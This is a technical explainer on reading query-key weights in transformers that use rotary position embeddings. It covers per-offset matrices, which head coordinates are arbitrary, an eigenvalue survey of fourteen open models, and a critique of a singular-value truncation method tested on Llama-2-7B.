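# Reading Query-Key Weights in Transformers with Rotary Position Embeddings

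## The query-key matrix and what rotation does to it

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token at each position. Information moves between positions only through attention heads, which run in parallel in each layer and copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. What a head does depends on its weights, which are matrices of numbers set during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, want to work out a head's behaviour from its weights, without running the model.

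In one family of transformers, the standard way to start analyzing an attention head is to multiply its query and key matrices together and study the product. Many current models instead encode position with rotary position embeddings. In those models, this product gives the head's true score only when a token attends to itself. At every other distance, the score is computed with a different matrix.

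### A head's four matrices

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the vocabulary that most of this work uses. Each token has a vector called the residual stream, which at any depth is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head works in a much smaller space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. The coordinates of that smaller space are called head coordinates, and d_h is their number.

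A head has four weight matrices. W_Q turns the stream vector x of the attending token into a query, q = W_Q x. W_K turns the stream vector y of an earlier token into a key, k = W_K y. The dot product of query and key is the score. Implementations divide it by the square root of d_h, a constant that does not affect the analysis below. A softmax converts the scores for all earlier tokens and the attending token itself into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors, W_V y, and W_O writes the result back into the stream.

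Written out, the score is xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y. Queries and keys matter only through this product, so Elhage and colleagues replace W_Q and W_K with a single query-key matrix, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. They also merge the value and output matrices into the output-value matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V. W_QK determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what it moves from there. W_QK defines a bilinear form, a function of two vectors that is linear in each. In a model of width 4,096 it has almost 17 million entries, but its rank is at most d_h because the head's queries and keys have only d_h dimensions.

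### Reading W_QK when nothing rotates

The most direct way to use W_QK is to compute a table of scores for pairs of tokens. In the first layer the stream holds only embeddings, so if W_E is the embedding matrix, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E contains the head's score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens the table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues looked for large entries in this table and the matching one for W_OV, using one-layer, attention-only models. They found that some heads handle a quirk of tokenisation. " Ralph" with a leading space is one token, but "Ralph" without it splits into "R" and "alph". Such a head attends from "R" back to " Ralph" and raises the probability of "alph".

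Even without rotation, large entries in different rows of these tables cannot be compared directly. Each row belongs to one query token, and softmax ignores any constant added to all of a query's scores. Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to normalise the tables.

A singular value decomposition gives a shorter description of W_QK as a ranked list of paired directions, one for the query and one for the key. In later layers, a researcher can also examine which earlier heads a given head reads from. If an earlier head has written W_OV z into the residual stream at some position, a later head that uses this as a key computes xᵀ W_QK W_OV z. The size of the product W_QK W_OV, relative to the sizes of its two factors, therefore measures how strongly the heads connect. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, and the same calculation with W_QK transposed gives Q-composition.

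This measure led to their best-known result. In a two-layer model, one first-layer head, a previous-token head, attended mainly to the token immediately before the query. Its output fed the keys of several second-layer heads, which Elhage and colleagues named induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. This works because the previous-token head has labelled each position with the identity of the token before it, and the induction head's query matches that label. The product of the matrices along this path had mostly positive eigenvalues, as one would expect of a matrix that matches a token with itself. The first published plot of composition scores contained an error because a software library had reordered the factors inside a matrix norm. The corrected plot still showed the link to the previous-token head, but it also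 showed that two of the induction heads relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

All of these methods treat W_QK as a fixed rule for matching contents. *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms* (O'Desky, 2026) explains that this holds in several position schemes. If a model adds a position vector p to each x, the score expands into four terms: content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. The content-with-content term always uses W_QK. ALiBi also uses W_QK for the content term, and subtracts a separate penalty proportional to distance. Rotary attention has no separate position terms. It puts all the positional information into the bilinear form, which therefore changes with distance.

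Elhage and colleagues knew of this difficulty. Their small models add sinusoidal position vectors just before W_Q and W_K, which keeps position out of the residual stream. One reason, given in a technical note, is that this avoids "distorted QK matrices like rotary". The models that later researchers most wanted to read use rotary embeddings, so they have this distortion.

### Rotary embeddings

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced rotary position embeddings, which encode absolute position with a rotation while making the attention score depend on relative position. *Rotary embeddings*, a 2021 blog post from the open research group EleutherAI, derives the rotation for a query with two coordinates, treated as one complex number. A function must mark the query with its position m and the key with its position n, and the score may depend only on the two vectors and on m −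 n. When the query and key are at the same position, the score must equal the score at position zero, so the simplest choice is to keep the vectors' lengths and change only their angles. Because the score can depend on position only through m − n, the angle must also grow by an equal step from each position to the next. The function therefore rotates the query by mθ and the key by nθ, for some fixed angle θ.

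A longer query is cut into pairs of coordinates, and each pair gets its own θ. Such a pair is a frequency block. At position m the model multiplies both coordinates of the block by the matrix with rows

(cos mθ, −sin mθ) and (sin mθ, cos mθ).

R(m) is the block-diagonal matrix made up of these rotations. Block t usually turns by θ_t = 10,000^(−2t/d_h) radians per token, for t from 0 to d_h/2 − 1, so the first block turns by one radian per token and each later one turns more slowly.

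The model rotates queries and keys in every layer, after applying W_Q and W_K. It doesn't rotate values or the residual stream, so W_OV has the same meaning as in a model without rotary embeddings, and existing methods for analyzing it still apply.

Rotary embeddings spread because they worked and added little computation. In EleutherAI's comparison on small models, validation loss was 2.759 with rotary embeddings, 2.801 with T5's learned distance biases and 2.809 with learned position vectors. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls them a core component of transformers for language, vision and 3D data.

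### One matrix for each offset

Take a query at position m and a key at position n, and let the offset be Δ = m − n. In a causal model, where tokens attend only backwards or to themselves, it is never negative. Undoing one rotation and applying another amounts to a single rotation by the difference, so the score is

(R(m)q)ᵀ(R(n)k) = qᵀ R(n − m) k = xᵀ W_Qᵀ R(−Δ) W_K y.

Wendler (2025), in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*, writes the score in this form. The matrix in the middle is the one that the head uses at offset Δ:

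M(Δ) = W_Qᵀ R(−Δ) W_K.

At offset zero the rotation is the identity and M(0) = W_QK. That is the zero-offset matrix.

To see what happens at other offsets, consider a single frequency block. Two rows of W_Q produce its query coordinates; call them a and b, written as column vectors. Two rows of W_K, c and e, produce its key coordinates. So q₁ = aᵀx, q₂ = bᵀx, k₁ = cᵀy and k₂ = eᵀy. The rotation by −Δθ turns the key into (k₁ cos Δθ + k₂ sin Δθ, −k₁ sin Δθ + k₂ cos Δθ). The dot product with the query, after sorting the terms, is

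cos(Δθ)(q₁k₁ + q₂k₂) + sin(Δθ)(q₁k₂ − q₂k₁).

Put the rows back in and add up the blocks, and the whole family appears:

M(Δ) = Σ over blocks of cos(Δθ)(acᵀ + beᵀ) + sin(Δθ)(aeᵀ − bcᵀ).

The matrix acᵀ + beᵀ is the block's cosine part, and aeᵀ − bcᵀ is its sine part. The cosine part measures how closely the query and key align in the block's plane. The sine part is largest when the key is a quarter turn ahead of the query. At offset zero, every sine is zero and every cosine is one, so W_QK is the sum of only the cosine parts.

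Complex numbers shorten the formula. If the block's query is q₁ + iq₂ and its key is k₁ + ik₂, the block's score is Re[(q₁ + iq₂)(k₁ − ik₂)e^(iΔθ)]. For fixed vectors, this is a cosine wave in Δ. Its amplitude is the product of the query's and key's lengths, and its starting phase is the angle between them. A rotary head's score, as a function of distance, is a sum of d_h/2 such waves. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) applies the same notation to the weights, forming the complex matrix (a + ib)(c − ie)ᵀ for each frequency. The matrix's real part is the cosine part, and its imaginary part is the sine part with the sign reversed.

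In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish rotation, which multiplies, from older schemes, which add. A distance bias adds a number to the score that depends only on how far apart the two tokens are. Rotation multiplies the match between their contents by something that depends on distance, so a head can favour one kind of token three places back and another kind thirty places back. When they trained six-layer models to classify the distance between two marked words, the rotary model learned fastest and reached the highest test accuracy.

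With rotation, the query and key weights hold as much information about a head as before, but no single matrix summarizes it. A model that takes in 8,000 tokens uses 8,000 different matrices in every head, one for each offset from 0 to 7,999. In a head of dimension 128, all of them are weighted sums of the same 128 matrices, 64 cosine parts and 64 sine parts, each of rank at most two. Only the coefficients cos(Δθ) and sin(Δθ) change with the offset, and anyone can compute them in advance because the model's designers choose the frequencies. Longer contexts add more matrices, but these are still weighted sums of the same 128.

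The family is even more constrained than this count suggests. O'Desky shows that, in head coordinates, applying one fixed operator Δ times to the form at offset 0 gives the form at offset Δ. The forms at offsets 0 and 1 therefore determine all the rest. The same is true of the full-size matrices if W_Q and W_K have full rank. For example, M(2) equals M(1) M(0)⁺ M(1), where M(0)⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M(0). Every M(Δ) also reads from the same part of the residual stream, so if W_K sends a direction of the stream to zero, that direction adds nothing to a key's score at any distance.

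Zero is the only offset at which all the cosine weights equal one, so M(0) should not be thought of as the centre of the family with the other members scattered around it. In *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, Bento (2026) splits M(Δ) into M(0), the static term, and a remainder, the positional perturbation. In each block, the remainder has weights cos(Δθ) − 1 and sin(Δθ). When a block has made half a turn, its share of the remainder is minus two times its cosine part, which is twice the size of that block's static term.

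### Signs and pairings

Papers use different sign conventions for Δ, so it is worth checking the sign before comparing any two of them. *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) gives the complex formula with e^(i(m−n)θ), where m is the query's position, which matches the convention here. Wendler indexes the rotation by key position minus query position, and O'Desky applies a positive power of the rotation to the query. Both get the same scores. Li counts backwards, so the previous token is at −1, but Li's imaginary parts also have the opposite sign, which compensates.

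Two other formulas need more care. Bento places R(Δ) between query and key, where Δ is the query position minus the key position. Gu and colleagues print the transpose of R(j − i), where i is the query position and j is the key position. With the rotation matrix given above, either formula reverses the sign of every sine term, so a head that attends to the previous token would appear to prefer the next one.

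Another easy mistake is pairing the wrong coordinates, because implementations differ. EleutherAI's post prints two. One pairs neighbouring coordinates, the first with the second and the third with the fourth. The other pairs each coordinate in the first half of the vector with its counterpart in the second half, so in a fully rotated head of dimension 128 the first goes with the sixty-fifth. Models trained under either convention work equally well, but anyone splitting a head into blocks has to use the pairing the model was trained with.

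Neither mistake affects the scores at offset zero, where there is no relative rotation. Reconstructed scores can therefore match the model's perfectly on the diagonal, where each token attends to itself, and still be wrong at every other offset. Li also rebuilt full scores from the per-frequency matrices and matched them to the model's within about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic, a test that would expose both mistakes.

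### One block in numbers

Let θ = 1, so that the block turns by one radian, about 57 degrees, per token. If query and key are both (1, 0), the score is cos Δ. It starts at 1, falls to 0.54 one token back, and is −0.42 at two tokens and −0.99 at three. The same pair of contents goes from a full match to an almost complete mismatch within three tokens. Other choices of query and key give other curves:

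| Query | Key | Offset 0 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 | Offset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.54 | −0.42 | −0.99 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | −0.84 | −0.91 | −0.14 |
| (0.54, −0.84) | (1, 0) | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 | −0.42 |

The scores in the second and third rows come entirely from the sine part. W_QK alone gives both pairs a score of zero, but when the key is two tokens back, the head scores one pair at 0.91 and the other at −0.91. In the last row, the query is the key rotated back by one radian, and the score peaks when the key is at the previous token.

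Wendler uses the last of these to build a previous-token head by hand. Suppose that one component of the residual stream is always 1. W_K can then map every token to the same key, (1, 0) in each block, and W_Q can map every token to that key rotated back by one position and multiplied by a factor α. The scores then don't depend on content. With 64 head coordinates, and so 32 blocks, the score one token back is 32α. The score at offset zero is α times the sum of the 32 values of cos θ, or about 30.9α. The two scores are close because most blocks hardly turn in one step, and nearly all of the gap comes from the fastest few. A large α widens the gap enough for the softmax to concentrate on the previous token. M(0) alone gives every token the same score, 30.9α, and doesn't show that the head favors the previous position.

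Rotation alone does not guarantee that the dependency between tokens decays with distance, a property often credited to rotary embeddings and listed among their advantages by Su and colleagues. Wendler's notes include a case where the decay happens. If all tokens are identical and W_Q equals W_K, every wave starts at its peak, so the score is highest at offset zero. But the previous-token head uses the same rotation, and its score peaks at a different offset. The preference for near tokens in Wendler's example therefore comes from the weights and inputs.

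The blocks in a real head rotate at very different speeds. With base 10,000 and dimension 128, the fastest block completes a turn in about 6 tokens and the slowest in about 54,000, with each period some 15 per cent longer than the one before. The block halfway between them, at θ = 0.01, takes 628 tokens. In a text of 2,048 tokens, 23 of the 64 blocks never complete a turn. The slowest has turned by only 0.12 radians after a thousand tokens, so its cosine is still 0.99 and its contribution to M(Δ) is close to its contribution to M(0). For the fastest block, M(0) is already a poor guide at the next token. The accuracy of M(0) as a description of a head therefore depends on which blocks carry the head's large weights and on the distances at which it attends.

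### Which head coordinates are arbitrary

A head's scores do not uniquely determine its query and key weights. Without rotation, multiplying every key by any invertible matrix G and every query by the inverse transpose of G leaves all the scores unchanged, because the two changes cancel inside W_Qᵀ W_K. For a head of dimension 128, G has 16,384 free entries. Because G is arbitrary, a single coordinate of a query means nothing by itself, and Elhage and colleagues class queries and keys among the quantities that have no privileged basis. W_QK is the same for every choice of G, which is a large part of its appeal.

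With rotation in between, the changed score contains G⁻¹ R(−Δ) G where the original had R(−Δ). For the two scores to agree at every offset, G has to commute with all the rotations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) proves that when the frequencies all differ, G can only rotate the query and key by the same angle within each block and multiply the key by some factor while dividing the query by it. It can't mix coordinates from different blocks. G therefore has 128 free parameters instead of 16,384, an angle and a factor for each of 64 blocks. Bento arrives at the same group.

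In the block with θ = 1, doubling the first query coordinate and halving the first key coordinate leaves W_QK unchanged, because the two factors cancel in the first term of the offset-zero score, q₁k₁ + q₂k₂. But it can change scores at other offsets. For example, the query (1, 0) becomes (2, 0) while the key (0, 1) stays the same, so their score at a quarter turn rises from 1 to 2. At offsets of 1 and 2 tokens, the score rises from 0.84 to 1.68 and from 0.91 to 1.82. For the query (0, 1) and the key (1, 0), the same change halves every score.

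The blocks before and after the change belong to two different heads with the same W_QK. No statistic computed from W_QK alone, such as a token table, the singular values or the signs of the eigenvalues, can distinguish them. As a control, Li used another change of this kind, shuffling the rotated coordinates of queries and keys in the same way. This leaves W_QK identical, but contents that used to rotate slowly may now rotate fast.

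*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* finds two exceptions: changes may mix blocks that have the same frequency, and coordinates that a model leaves unrotated keep the full freedom of an ordinary head.

*GaugeQuant* (2026) is subject to the same restriction when it looks for rotations of a model's internal coordinates that make its numbers easier to store at low precision. It can use any rotation of a head's space on the value and output side, but between queries and keys it can choose only one angle per block, and it does not use these angles because they are too few to suppress outliers. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes a change that rotary embeddings do permit, scaling all of a head's queries up and all its keys down by the same factor. This scales the gradients of the two matrices in opposite directions, so it can change a ranking of heads by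 gradient size even though the scores and the model's output stay the same. For the same reason, the length of a row of W_Q is uninformative without the matching rows of W_K.

The smaller freedom helps when reading weights. In an ordinary head, no way of pairing the 128 coordinates is better than another. Rotation singles out 64 planes, so a researcher can measure how much of a head's matching takes place in each. The axes within a plane remain arbitrary, so the rows a, b, c and e still mean little individually, but the block's cosine and sine parts stay the same under every permitted change.

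## Reading the matrix at offset zero: a survey of fourteen models and a test in Llama-2-7B

The simplest way to deal with rotation is to ignore it and analyze W_QK as if the head used it at every distance. In a rotary head, W_QK is M(0), the matrix at offset zero. O'Desky does this for the two rotary models in a survey of 9,512 heads from fourteen open models. The two are Pythia-70m, with 48 heads, and Mistral-Small-24B, with 1,280, and together they have 14 per cent of the heads surveyed. The other twelve models don't raise the problem, because the four GPT-2 and six OPT models use learned position vectors and the two BLOOM models use ALiBi.

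### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts

Any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part, S = (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, T = (M − Mᵀ)/2. If the attending token and the earlier token swap contents but keep their positions, the score from S stays the same and the score from T changes sign. A head that attends to tokens similar to the attending one has a mostly symmetric matrix. A head that attends from verbs to nouns but not from nouns to verbs also needs an antisymmetric part.

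An antisymmetric matrix gives every vector a score of zero with itself. At offset zero, a rotary head always scores a token with itself, so T, the antisymmetric part of M(0), affects no score at the one offset where M(0) is exact. T matters only because the cosine parts that make up M(0) also contribute to scores at other offsets, with different weights.

### Equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues

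In every head surveyed, S has exactly 2d_h nonzero eigenvalues, half of them positive and half negative. O'Desky took up the question from Migliarini, who had studied one GPT-2 head. Migliarini counted 33 negative eigenvalues among the 64 largest by magnitude and suggested that negative eigenvalues cause the head's self-suppressing behaviour. That head has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues in total, as does every other head in the model. The presence of negative eigenvalues therefore can't explain behaviour specific to one head, though their sizes might.

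O'Desky proves that the even split follows from the way a head is built. Stack W_Q on top of W_K to get a single map that sends a stream vector x to the pair (q, k). The theorem assumes that this map is surjective, meaning that every combination of a query and a key comes from some x. One way to see the result is to look at a token's score with itself:

xᵀSx = q · k = ¼|q + k|² − ¼|q − k|².

This is positive on the d_h independent directions where q = k and negative on another d_h where q = −k. The remaining directions of the stream produce neither a query nor a key, so it is zero there.

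If d_h is at most half the width of the stream, almost every choice of W_Q and W_K satisfies the assumption. A head with W_K = W_Q is an exception. In that case q − k is always zero, and S has d_h positive eigenvalues and no negative ones.

O'Desky notes that the theorem also covers rotary attention. The reason is that the rotation can move into the query map:

M(Δ) = W_Qᵀ R(−Δ) W_K = (R(Δ) W_Q)ᵀ W_K.

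So M(Δ) is the zero-offset matrix of a different head, whose query map is R(Δ)W_Q. R(Δ) is invertible, so if (q, k) can take every value, (R(Δ)q, k) can too. The stacked map therefore stays surjective, so the symmetric part of M(Δ) has d_h positive and d_h negative eigenvalues at every offset.

### The bias towards symmetry

O'Desky measures how symmetric a head is by its symmetric energy, ‖S‖²/‖M‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is 1 for a symmetric matrix and 0 for an antisymmetric one. If W_Q and W_K are random, it averages 1/2 + 1/(2N), where N is the width of the stream. Depending on the model, between 76 and 99 per cent of trained heads lie above that average. For Mistral-Small-24B the average is 0.5001, so a head at 0.51 counts as biased toward symmetry. The percentages don't measure how far above the average the heads lie, though some heads are almost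 entirely symmetric.

The theorem applies at every offset, but the symmetric energy can change from one offset to the next. It equals 1/2 + tr(M²)/(2‖M‖²), and rotation can alter both the trace and the norm. Take a head with a single block and θ = 1. Let its two query coordinates read the orthonormal stream directions u and v. Let the first key coordinate read 0.8u + 0.6w and the second 0.8v + 0.6z, where w and z are two further orthonormal directions. The symmetric energy is then 1/2 + 0.32 cos 2Δ. S has four nonzero eigenvalues, in two equal pairs:

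| Offset | Symmetric energy | Positive eigenvalue (twice) | Negative eigenvalue (twice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.59 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.18 | −0.51 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.10 | −0.89 |

Every row has two positive and two negative eigenvalues, as the theorem requires, but their sizes change a great deal with the offset. At offset zero, this head gives similar tokens high scores. Two tokens back, its matrix is mostly antisymmetric. Three tokens back, the matrix is about as symmetric as at offset zero, but the negative eigenvalues are now the large ones, so the head gives similar tokens low scores.

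A full-size head changes more slowly because most of its blocks rotate very little over short distances. In an idealised head of dimension 128 with base 10,000, where W_Q equals W_K and all the rows are orthonormal, the symmetric energy is the mean of cos²(Δθ) over the 64 blocks. This mean is 1 at offset zero, 0.95 at the previous token, 0.80 ten tokens back and 0.65 a hundred tokens back. A trained head's values can differ from these. O'Desky's figures for the two rotary models cover only offset zero. In Pythia-70m, rotation applies to only the first quarter of each head's coordinates, so M(0) should be a better guide to other offsets there than in Mistral.

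The survey also compares the sizes of the positive and negative eigenvalues. O'Desky sorts both lists, pairs them by rank and adds up the squared differences. If the total is at most 2 per cent of ‖S‖², the head's spectrum counts as symmetric about zero. Half of Pythia-70m's heads meet this test, as do 54 per cent of Mistral's and 50 and 55 per cent in the two BLOOM models. In the GPT-2 and OPT models the share runs from 6 to 34 per cent, and most of the OPT heads have larger positive eigenvalues. The difference seems to depend on whether position vectors pass through W_QK, as they do only in GPT-2 and OPT. O'Desky doesn't test that explanation, and the survey includes only two rotary models. The test result also depends on the offset, since the spectrum of the one-block head above is skewed positive at offset zero and negative at offset three.

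### Symmetry scores for models that rotate

In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) give a possible cause of symmetry in W_QK, but it applies to encoders and so doesn't explain O'Desky's finding, since all fourteen models in that survey are decoders. Saponati and colleagues derive that when a model uses token j to predict token i, a training step changes W_QK in proportion to x_i x_jᵀ, the outer product of the two tokens' vectors. BERT and similar encoders learn to fill in masked words from the text on both sides, so they use i to predict j as well as j to predict i. If the two updates have similar coefficients, their sum is close to symmetric. Decoders lack this balance because they predict the next token from earlier ones. For them, Saponati and colleagues derive a different effect, directionality, in which a few columns of W_QK grow unusually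 large.

The paper never mentions rotation. Its model of a transformer adds position vectors to the embeddings and computes every score with one fixed matrix. Its measurements nevertheless include many rotary models, and for those the matrix is M(0). The symmetry score is meant to run from −1 for an antisymmetric matrix to 1 for a symmetric one, although the formula as printed has an extra factor of two and would give a symmetric matrix 2. These are some of the medians across layers:

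| Model | Type | Position scheme | Symmetry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | encoder | learned vectors | 0.51 |
| ModernBERT-base | encoder | rotary | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 | decoder | learned vectors | 0.15 |
| LLaMA2-7B | decoder | rotary | 0.12 |
| GPT-J | decoder | rotary | 0.11 |
| LLaMA3-8B | decoder | rotary | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | decoder | rotary | 0.00 |

Rotation probably doesn't explain the two zeros, since LLaMA2-7B and GPT-J also use rotation and score about the same as GPT-2. In LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B, unlike LLaMA2-7B, several query heads share one key head. LLaMA2-70B shares keys too and scores 0.02. Saponati and colleagues define query and key matrices of equal size and don't describe how they combined them in models where the sizes differ. They also add up the matrices of all the heads in a layer and score the sum, which no head uses because each head applies its own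 softmax to its own scores. Mistral-Small-24B also has shared keys. O'Desky, who scores heads one at a time, found at least 76 per cent of that model's heads above the random average.

The training argument has a counterpart for rotary encoders. Suppose token i comes Δ positions after token j. Using j to predict i changes M(Δ), while using i to predict j changes M(−Δ). Balanced training therefore pushes M(−Δ) towards the transpose of M(Δ), rather than pushing M(Δ) towards its own transpose. These conditions are the same at offset zero, so M(0) is the only matrix in the family that this argument predicts to be symmetric, and the right one to check in an encoder. ModernBERT's score of 0.18 is low for an encoder, but a single model can't show whether rotation is responsible.

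Rotation may affect directionality less. Saponati and colleagues compare the total norm of unusually large rows with that of unusually large columns, so that −1 means the outliers are all columns. Mistral-7B and GPT-2 both score −0.58, against −0.08 for BERT-base. The results table lists LLaMA3-8B twice, at −0.65 and 0.01, with no explanation of the difference. Each column of M(Δ) is a column of W_K multiplied by R(−Δ) and then by W_Qᵀ. Its length is the length of that key column times a factor between W_Q's smallest and largest singular values. These limits don't depend on Δ, so a stream coordinate with very large key weights will tend to have a large column at every offset. However, the limits can be far apart, and the published scores are for offset zero.

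### Removing singular directions in Llama-2-7B

Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, go further than measuring M(0): they remove parts of it and run the model. They start from the singular value decomposition of a head's W_QK and call each pair of directions a mode. Mode i has a query direction u_i, a key direction v_i and a strength σ_i. The method runs a small calibration set through the model and measures how much the layer's inputs vary from token to token along u_i and along v_i. The importance of the mode is

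σ_i × √(variance along u_i × variance along v_i).

In a head without rotation, a mode along which all keys have the same value adds the same amount to every score in a query's row. This doesn't change the softmax output, however large σ_i is. Sanyal and colleagues keep modes in order of importance until they account for a share 1 − ε of the total, and drop the rest.

The variance term helps in models without rotation. Ranking the modes in layers 4 to 7 of RoBERTa by σ_i alone gave an F1 score of 20.73 on NewsQA, a question-answering test. Ranking them by importance gave 59.77 while keeping about ten fewer modes per head.

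Llama-2-7B is the only rotary model among the paper's seven. The method classified layers 8 to 11 as redundant. Sanyal and colleagues truncated those layers and, for comparison, layers 4 to 7, using ε = 0.1 for both. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam.

| Measure | Unmodified | Layers 8–11 truncated | Layers 4–7 truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
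| Perplexity on WikiText-2 | 5.47 | 5.58 | 8.11 |
| MMLU, per cent correct | 45.30 | 44.65 | 40.85 |

Truncating the flagged layers lowered the score on a third test, TruthfulQA, from 0.536 to 0.495, a larger relative loss than on the other two tests. The paper gives no TruthfulQA figure for layers 4 to 7.

Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that a rotary head uses a family of matrices and call M(0) a proxy for that family. They defend the proxy with three arguments from the mathematics and one from the results in the table.

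### Does rotation spare the discarded modes?

The first argument is that rotation adds no rank and no new input directions. This is correct, since every M(Δ) reads from the same part of the residual stream. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that their choice of modes doesn't depend on position, but that doesn't follow, because rotation changes which query directions the head pairs with which key directions, and how strongly. The method chooses among those directions using the singular vectors of M(0).

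A small example shows how much this can matter. Let x₁ and x₂ be the attending token's components along two orthonormal stream directions, and let y₁ and y₂ be the earlier token's components along two others. A one-block head has the query (3x₁, x₂) and the key (3y₁, y₂). With φ = Δθ, its score is

cos φ (9x₁y₁ + x₂y₂) + 3 sin φ (x₁y₂ − x₂y₁).

At offset zero, the head has two modes, one pairing x₁ with y₁ at strength 9 and the other pairing x₂ with y₂ at strength 1. After a quarter turn, it instead pairs x₁ with y₂ and x₂ with y₁, both at strength 3. Dropping the weaker mode at offset zero leaves a score of 9 cos φ x₁y₁ at rotation angle φ. This score is zero at a quarter turn, so everything the head does at that distance is lost. In a block with θ = 0.01, a quarter turn corresponds to about 157 tokens back.

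The second argument is an error bound. Write q\* and k\* for the query and key after truncation. The error in the score is (q − q\*)ᵀR(−Δ)k + q\*ᵀR(−Δ)(k − k\*). Rotation preserves length, so the error is at most

|q − q\*| |k| + |q\*| |k − k\*|,

and Δ doesn't appear. Sanyal and colleagues infer that the error can't be small at short range and grow with distance. But a ceiling that is the same everywhere doesn't stop the error from rising towards it. In the example, take a query token with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 and a key token with y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1. The bound is 3 at every offset. The actual error is 0 at offset zero and 3 after a quarter turn.

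The third argument concerns modes along which all tokens have the same value. Sanyal and colleagues accept that under rotation softmax no longer cancels such a mode exactly, but they argue that the remaining bias depends on distance and never on content. In the example, suppose x₂ and y₂ equal 1 for every token, so that the second mode has zero variance and the method drops it. This removes the terms cos φ + 3 sin φ (x₁ − y₁). Once the block rotates, the constant component of the query multiplies a varying component of the key, which produces the term −3 sin φ y₁. This term depends on the earlier token's content, and softmax doesn't remove it.

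The case for the proxy therefore has to rest on the measurements. The discarded modes may not matter in Llama-2-7B, since M(0) remains a good approximation for slow blocks.

### Which coordinates did the rotation act on?

The bound also requires the truncated query and key to be in the same head coordinates as the originals. Sanyal and colleagues write that the bound holds "because RoPE is applied in the original head coordinates", but their replacement weights, as written, are not in those coordinates. In the notation used here, row i of the new W_Q is √σ_i u_iᵀ and row i of the new W_K is √σ_i v_iᵀ, with one row for each retained mode. Sanyal and colleagues then apply the standard rotation to the resulting queries and keys, padding them with zeros if an implementation expects all 128 coordinates.

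Those rows are ordered by importance, so the most important mode goes into the first coordinate, which turns by one radian per token. Three tokens back, that mode's contribution has almost completely reversed in sign, even if the trained head had kept it in a block that hardly moves. Even when the method keeps every mode and the new weights reproduce M(0) exactly, the scores at other offsets change, because the new weights involve a change of head coordinates that does not commute with the rotation. The inequality still holds, since it is true of any q\* and k\*, but it no longer gives a useful guarantee, because |q − q\*| includes the change of coordinates and can be large when no mode is missing.

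One can truncate in the original coordinates by projecting the stream onto the retained directions and then applying the old W_Q and W_K. At offset zero this gives the same truncated matrix, and the rotation acts on the blocks the model was trained with. But each query and key still has 128 coordinates, so computing the scores takes as many operations as before.

The paper doesn't link to any code, and it is unclear from the text which version produced the Llama figures. The small loss in layers 8 to 11 fits better with a rotation in the original coordinates, because rotating the singular modes would have disturbed the positional behaviour of every head in those four layers, but this is only an inference from the outcome. If the rotation did act on the singular modes, the gap between the two groups of layers might mainly reflect how well each group tolerates scrambled positions.

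Even with the original coordinates, the comparison is weaker evidence than Sanyal and colleagues suggest. They argue that if M(0) were a poor proxy, truncation would have harmed both groups of layers. But layers 8 to 11 may tolerate more damage of any kind. A control would remove the same number of modes from the same layers, chosen at random or from M(Δ) at another offset. Using the same ε also doesn't ensure that the two groups lose equal amounts. In ViT-B, an image model, the same threshold saved 2.47 per cent of computation in layers 0 to 2 and only 0.76 per cent in the flagged layers 6 to 8. For Llama-2-7B, they report the saving only for the flagged layers. They leave to future work a version that selects whole frequency blocks or decomposes the family of matrices.

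### What stays the same at every offset

The entries below group the properties of M(0) by whether they carry over to the other offsets. The entries assume that W_Q and W_K have full rank and, for the eigenvalue signs, that the stacked map is surjective.

| Property | Same at every offset? | Reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Yes | R(−Δ) is invertible |
| Stream directions the head reads | Yes | W_Q and W_K fix them before the rotation acts |
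| Number of positive and negative eigenvalues of the symmetric part | Yes | R(Δ)W_Q and W_K still form a surjective map |
| Product of the nonzero singular values | Yes | A rotation has determinant 1 |
| Individual singular values | No | 9 and 1 become 3 and 3 after a quarter turn |
| Singular vectors | No | Rotation pairs the directions differently |
| Eigenvalues of the matrix or of its symmetric part | No | The largest in size for S goes from 0.90 to −0.89 in three tokens |
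| Symmetric energy | No | 0.82 falls to 0.29 in two tokens |

The full-rank assumption is realistic. A matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest, is infinite when the matrix lacks full rank. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* reports condition numbers below 1,000, usually far below, for W_Q and W_K in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

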